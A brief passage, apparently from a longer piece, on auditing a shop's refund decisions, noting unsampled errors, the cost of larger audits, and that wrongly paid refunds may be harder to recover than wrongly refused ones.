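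The remaining four errors may have nothing in common, and most errors like them will go unnoticed in the decisions nobody sampled. A larger audit would find more of them, but it would take one person-day for every 120 cases. The shop can still pay customers it wrongly refused, but it may not be able to recover refunds it wrongly paid.
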